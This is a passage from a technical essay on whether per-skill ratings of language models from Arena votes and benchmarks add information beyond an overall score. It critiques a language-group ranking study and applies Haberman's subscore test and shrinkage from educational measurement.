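The study also includes an extreme example of extrapolation. Using an older set of about 55,000 votes, it estimated how the strength of five models changed with prompt length. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, ranked clearly last on the shortest prompts. Its estimated rank rose with length until it was first on prompts of more than 455 tokens, including ones too long for it to process. The confidence sets were more sensible, since beyond 1,127 tokens they included every rank from 1 to 5 for every model.

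### Do languages matter more than tasks?

Moondra and colleagues used the same release of votes to compare the effects of task and language. They fitted one global ranking of 52 models to 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties. They then fitted separate rankings for tasks, languages, language families and combinations of these, leaving out groups with fewer than 50 votes.

The rankings by task were similar to the global ranking, but the rankings by language were very different. Within a language family, each of the top five models was on average 5 to 14 places away from its global rank. Grok-4 ranked third globally but last in votes from speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. The researchers concluded that a global ranking averages together groups of voters who disagree, and that these groups are divided mainly by language.

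The difference in group size could explain much of this pattern, because chance affects small groups more. Language groups tend to be smaller because there are 116 languages but only 10 tasks, and a prompt can have several task tags but only one language. Jung and colleagues counted 8,035 prompts with the mathematics tag in this release, while some language groups barely exceeded the minimum of 50 votes.

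The size of the reported effect also suggests a problem with the fits. The global ratings ran from 867 to 1144, a spread of 277 points, so the hundredfold larger spreads within languages would be nearly 28,000 points. A gap that large implies odds of about 10^69 to one. No voters are that consistent, but a fit can produce such numbers when a model has won or lost all of its few votes. The language rankings also had larger spreads than rankings from groups of random votes or of votes from the same hour, but the sizes of those groups aren't in the paper's text.

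One of their own results suggests that the differences between languages are modest. For each language with at least 100 votes, they calculated the share of votes in which the global ranking gave the actual winner at least a 55% chance. This share varied but was almost unrelated to the number of votes. Languages with the most votes have the most influence on the global ranking, so if speakers of languages with few votes had very different preferences, the ranking should predict their votes less well.

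Arena's own language rankings show how many votes such a comparison needs. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) ranked 176 models on French from 51,497 votes, far more than most of the 116 languages have. The leading model had 377 votes and a margin of ±33 points, and could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 23rd. The third-place model had 209 votes and could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 44th.

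### Is the global ranking close to random?

Moondra and colleagues also argue that the global ranking contains almost no information. They note that the top 50 models on Arena's website were within 50 points of one another in May 2026, so the best would beat the 50th only 53% of the time.

A 50-point lead gives a 57% chance of winning under the formula in the main part of the paper. The 53% figure comes from a conversion table in the appendix, which uses powers of e where the main formula uses powers of 10. The table can't be right for the paper's ratings, because it would give the first of the 52 models only a 67% chance against the last. The global ranking could then never have predicted a winner with 70% confidence, but the paper reports that it did so for about a tenth of the votes.

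The paper's abstract applies the 53% figure to the top 50 models in its own ranking, where it is even less accurate. The first model has 1144 points and the 50th has 876, so the first would beat the 50th about 82% of the time.

A 50-point lead gives a model a 57% chance of winning, which is a small advantage. With about 1,000 votes per model, that lead is still statistically clear, because the margin of error on the gap between two ratings is ±30 points.

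They also argue that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because for each vote for A over B there is another for B over A. That doesn't show that voters belong to groups with different preferences, since the same cancellation would occur if all voters had identical tastes and each vote included some luck. If A beats B with probability p above ½, the share of votes that cancel is 2 × (1 − p), which is 72% when p = 0.64, or a lead of 100 points.

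### What a small set of rankings can cover

Moondra and colleagues propose a small portfolio of rankings as an alternative to one global ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winning model at least a chosen probability of winning, here 65%. A portfolio covers the vote if any of its rankings does. The global ranking covered 21% of the votes, while a portfolio of five rankings covered more than 96%. The researchers took this as evidence that most voters fall into one of five groups.

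This measure is much too easy to satisfy. With the required probability at 50%, any ranking without ties, even a random one, covers every vote when paired with its exact reverse, because one of the two must put the winner first.

Stricter thresholds don't solve the problem, because a ranking with very large gaps between its scores can pass them. Five random rankings with such gaps would each give the winner a high probability half the time. The chance that all five are wrong about a vote is (½)^5, or about 3%, so together they would cover about 97% of the votes, which is as good as the published portfolio.

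The rankings the method selected fit this explanation. The five for the 65% threshold come from votes on Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics prompts, Arabic coding prompts and Romanian domain-knowledge prompts. One portfolio for a 95% threshold includes a ranking from votes on Latin prompts. Small groups produce the extreme scores that the measure rewards. The method can use the Thai ranking to cover a vote on an English prompt.

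A portfolio would be useful only if we could choose a ranking from it before knowing which model won. For a new prompt in Thai, we could use the Thai ranking and compare its predictions with the global ranking's on votes that were not used to build either one.

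## When does a skill rating say more than the overall score?

Arena votes suggest that a few models are specialists, but most models' ranks vary across skills no more than they would by chance. This may be because models that are good at one skill are usually good at the others. If so, the overall score already predicts each skill, and it is based on many more votes than any skill rating. Benchmarks offer a separate check, because many models have taken the same tests.

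### How much one number explains

Researchers usually start with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescale every column to the same spread. Principal component analysis then finds weighted sums of the columns. The first principal component is the sum that varies most from model to model. The second varies most among the sums that are uncorrelated with the first. When the first component gives every benchmark a similar positive weight, it is roughly an average score, and its share of the total variance measures how much of the variation in the table that average explains.

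In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied this to open models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Their benchmarks ranged from general knowledge and common sense to school mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%.

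Newer studies give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took its scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 copy of the same firm's leaderboard and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores.

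| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 84 leading models and many more benchmarks (133), although only 23.3% of the possible scores were available. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared.

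These percentages depend on the number of benchmarks as well as on how similar they are. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Zhu's 12 benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79, which gives 81%, close to the reported figure. An average correlation of 0.5 would still give 54%.

The remaining fifth of the variance can also mean large differences in ratings, because a standard deviation is the square root of a variance, and √0.2 is about 0.45. If coding ratings had a standard deviation of 200 Elo points across all models, and general ability explained 80% of their variance, the remaining variation would have a standard deviation of about 89 points. Some of that would be measurement error, but some models could still be specialists that are better at coding than their general ability predicts.

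Zhu tested whether benchmark scores contain useful information beyond an overall average by predicting each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, a plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, so a single number misses a little information about these models. The gain was larger than chance would explain under the linear methods, which predicted best. Methods based on decision trees predicted worse, and with them the plain average did better than the three factors.

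### The second component

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built its Epoch Capabilities Index on this regularity. Much like a single-skill rating for students, the index estimates one capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Epoch AI also compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A benchmark therefore typically predicts model rankings on a benchmark from another category almost as well as on one from its own.

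Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what the index leaves out. The first component explained only about half the variance in its collection of benchmarks. The lower figure isn't surprising, because this collection is more varied than the others, with video tests and computer games, and the analysis had to fill in missing scores from similar models. The second component was barely larger than random numbers would produce. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long job, and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

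A borderline component could be due to chance, but a later comparison is consistent with it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) calculated separate indexes for the two subjects. Most generations of Claude did better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general index would predict, although the mathematics shortfall was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

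Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component dominates. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or the abilities may be separate, with developers working on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look almost the same in both cases. But if the abilities are separate, a developer that concentrates on one skill will produce a specialist, and a general index will underrate that model in its own field.

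### Why weak models raise the correlations

All these figures depend on which models are in the table. In the following invented ratings, A to D are current leaders and E to H are older models.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1540 | 1480 | 1510 |
| B | 1510 | 1530 | 1520 |
| C | 1490 | 1470 | 1480 |
| D | 1460 | 1520 | 1490 |
| E | 1300 | 1320 | 1310 |
| F | 1200 | 1170 | 1185 |
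| G | 1080 | 1110 | 1095 |
| H | 1000 | 980 | 990 |

Across all eight models, mathematics and coding ratings have a correlation of 0.98, and one component explains 99% of the variance. Among the top four models, the correlation is −0.34. A's average rating is 20 points higher than D's, which implies that A wins 53% of votes, but A would win 61% on mathematics and 44% on coding. This difference isn't visible in the correlation of 0.98, which is high mostly because A and D are both far better than H at everything.

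The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model's rating on each skill is its general strength plus a separate deviation for that skill. If general strength has a standard deviation of g across models and the deviations have one of s, the correlation between two skills is

g² / (g² + s²)

For equally specialised models with deviations of 30 points, the correlation is 0.98 when general strength varies by 200 points, 0.50 when it varies by 30 and 0.20 when it varies by 15.

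Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. One of its benchmarks has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models so far apart in time will rank in a similar order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more between tests. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites Perlitz and colleagues, who showed more systematically that the measured agreement between benchmarks depends on which models are included, how many there are, and whether the comparison covers the whole ranking or only the top.

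### Evidence from leading models

One remedy is to subtract the effect of time. Krakauer fitted a trend line to each benchmark and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so models that were unusually good for their date at one task still tended to be unusually good at others. Zhu made a similar adjustment with a related measure, and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error on that drop included zero.

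Another remedy is to analyse each period separately. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among later ones. Krakauer reads this as a sign that models have begun to specialise, but the last group had only four models. We calculate that if four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance by chance, so we can learn almost nothing about recent models from the 64%.

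Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared 34 leading models from ten companies on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation between the two scores was 0.72, so coding scores accounted for about half the variance in science scores. Predictions of a model's science score from its coding score were typically off by 8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points below its predicted science score.

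This is better evidence of different profiles than anything in the wider collections, but it is weakened because most of the scores came from the models' developers and because scores depend on how much computing time a model gets to answer. Giving GPT-5.4 more computing time raised its science score by 7.8 points relative to its coding score, nearly as much as the typical prediction error. Some of the apparent differences between models may therefore come from their settings.

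Amin also notes that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on coding but 9.1 points apart on science. This is partly because the models were picked for having the highest coding scores, which tends to make their coding scores close but not their science scores.

### Haberman's test

A skill rating can be wrong because it uses few votes, while the overall score uses more votes but blends in other skills. Educational testers face the same choice when they decide whether to report separate marks for mathematics and science alongside a total. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes reporting a subscore only if it predicts the true skill better than the total score does.

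The calculation needs the reliability of each score. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) defines reliability as the correlation between scores on a test and scores on an equivalent one. For an arena, this is the correlation between the ratings from two independent sets of votes of the same size and kind. It also equals the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from true differences between models, so with a reliability of 0.70, the other 30% of the variance is due to chance.

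Haberman's test asks how much of the variance in true skill each score can predict:

- For the skill rating, the answer is its own reliability.
- For the overall score, it is the squared correlation between the true skill and the true overall strength, multiplied by the reliability of the overall score.

Suppose a coding rating has a reliability of 0.70 and the overall score has a reliability of 0.95. If true coding skill and true overall strength have a correlation of 0.9, the overall score predicts 0.9² × 0.95 = 0.77 of the variance in true coding skill. The coding rating predicts only 0.70, so the overall score is the better guide to coding. If the correlation is 0.7, the overall score predicts only 0.7² × 0.95 = 0.47, and the coding rating is a much better guide. The two are equally good guides at a correlation of about 0.86.

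Suppose true coding ratings have a standard deviation of 60 Elo points. An estimate of a model's true coding rating is typically off by 33 points if it is based on the measured coding rating. An estimate based on the overall score is typically off by 29 points when the correlation is 0.9 and by 44 when it is 0.7.

Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 tests taken by people, 16 of which had no subscore that added information beyond the overall score. Simulations suggested that, to add information, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a true correlation with the other subscores below roughly 0.85. These results agree with the M-Elo simulations, in which ordinary Elo predicted better than M-Elo when students' skills were similar.

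### How votes and similarity change the verdict

More votes help the skill rating more than the overall score. A rating from v votes has a standard error of about 347/√v points, so with a true standard deviation of 60 points its reliability is

60² / (60² + 347²/v)

With 78 coding votes per model, the coding rating has a reliability of 0.70. If 12% of all votes are on coding, each model has 650 votes in total, and the overall score has a reliability of 0.95, as in the example. Doubling the votes raises the coding rating's reliability to 0.82. The overall score's accuracy in predicting coding skill rises only from 0.77 to 0.79 and can't exceed 0.81, because the score includes other skills no matter how many votes are collected. With enough votes, the skill rating always predicts the skill better than the overall score does, unless the true correlation between the skill and the overall score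 is exactly 1.

| True correlation between coding and overall strength | Coding votes per model at which the coding rating wins |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | about 25 |
| 0.90 | about 120 |
| 0.95 | about 270 |
| 0.99 | about 1,450 |

The table assumes that models' coding strength typically differs by 60 points from what their overall strength would predict, and the results depend heavily on that spread. The coding rating is more informative than the overall rating roughly when its standard error is smaller than the spread. If the models on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 200 points, a correlation of 0.99 leaves typical differences of 28 points, and about 130 coding votes per model are enough. So the correlation of about 0.99 between Arena's overall and software rankings doesn't make the software ratings redundant.

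Among the top models, a skill rating can be no more informative than the overall score. Eight of the top ten models overall in November 2026 were also in the top ten for software. The gap between their software and overall scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is what chance would produce if each model had 10,000 votes. For those eight, the overall score is probably at least as good a guide to software skill as the software rating. The other two, both Claude models, ranked below 15th in software, so the gap probably varies more across all ten.

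A test's reliability also depends on which models are being compared. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) shows this for tests of social bias rather than skill. A test called Marked Personas had a reliability of 0.39 on ten leading models and 0.71 when six weaker models were added. To find out whether an arena's coding ratings separate the leading models, its operators should therefore calculate reliability among those models alone.

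### Estimating the true correlation

Haberman's test uses the correlation between true strengths, which nobody can observe. Noise in the ratings makes the observed correlation too low, so testers divide it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) gives an example from an exam for doctors in training. One subscore had a correlation of 0.80 with the rest of the exam. Its reliability was 0.73 and that of the rest was 0.92, so the corrected correlation was about 0.97. This leaves little room for a separate skill, and the subscore was almost entirely a noisier version of the total.

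Feinberg and Wainer also offer a shortcut:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × corrected correlation with the rest of the test

A subscore is worth reporting if the result is above 1. The result is 0.87 for the subscore just described and 1.31 for another on the same exam, which has a reliability of 0.86 and a corrected correlation of 0.41. The shortcut agreed with Haberman's test on all 12 subscores in the two exams. But it was derived from simulated exams, so an arena would do better to use the full calculation.

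The small number of models is a harder problem for arenas. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's test treats the estimated reliabilities and correlations as exact. That may be reasonable for an exam with thousands of candidates, but with 30 models, an estimated correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 0.95, and correcting for noise adds more error. The overall score could then predict from 61% to 86% of the variance in coding skill, so a coding rating with a reliability of 0.70 could be a better or worse predictor than the overall score. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test whether the difference is larger than expected by chance.

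Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that a chart of one model's strengths is right. Sinharay and colleagues split the mathematics and science questions of an exam for primary school teachers into three short versions, each with ten questions per subject. Of the 384 people who scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science on one version, only 68% did better in mathematics than in science on another. Of the 373 people with roughly the opposite pattern, only 49% did better in science the second time. The mathematics questions were easier on average, which helps explain why the first pattern repeated more often.

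### Combining the two scores

Shrinking a skill rating towards the overall score combines the two, so there is no need to choose between them. This helps because their errors are largely unrelated, so a weighted average can cancel some of both. With the best weights, the average can't do worse than either score alone, because one of the weights could be zero.

In the example with 78 coding votes out of 650 and a true correlation of 0.9, the best estimate of a model's true coding strength gives a weight of about 0.33 to its coding rating and 0.56 to its overall score, both measured from the average model. Suppose a model is 90 points above average on coding votes and 30 above average overall. Its estimated true coding strength is 0.70 × 90 = 63 points above average using the coding rating alone, 26 using the overall score alone, and about 46 using both.

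| True correlation | Variance predicted by the coding rating | By the overall score | By the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The full teachers' exam, with 30 questions per subject, shows the same gain in real data. Sinharay and colleagues calculated these figures for its four subjects:

| Subject | Subscore | Total score | Weighted average |
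|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the mathematics subscore passes Haberman's test, but in every subject a weighted average of the subscore and the overall score does better than either score alone. Averaging helps least in mathematics, where the subscore is already reliable.

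The main objection to the combined score is that it is hard to explain. A reading mark that depends partly on a pupil's writing seems unfair, and a developer might reasonably complain if its model's coding rating fell because voters disliked its poems. Sinharay and colleagues answer that the combined score better predicts how the candidate would do on another test of the same subject. That is a good reason to use it when choosing a model for coding, but like any shrunken estimate, it is less suitable for finding specialists.
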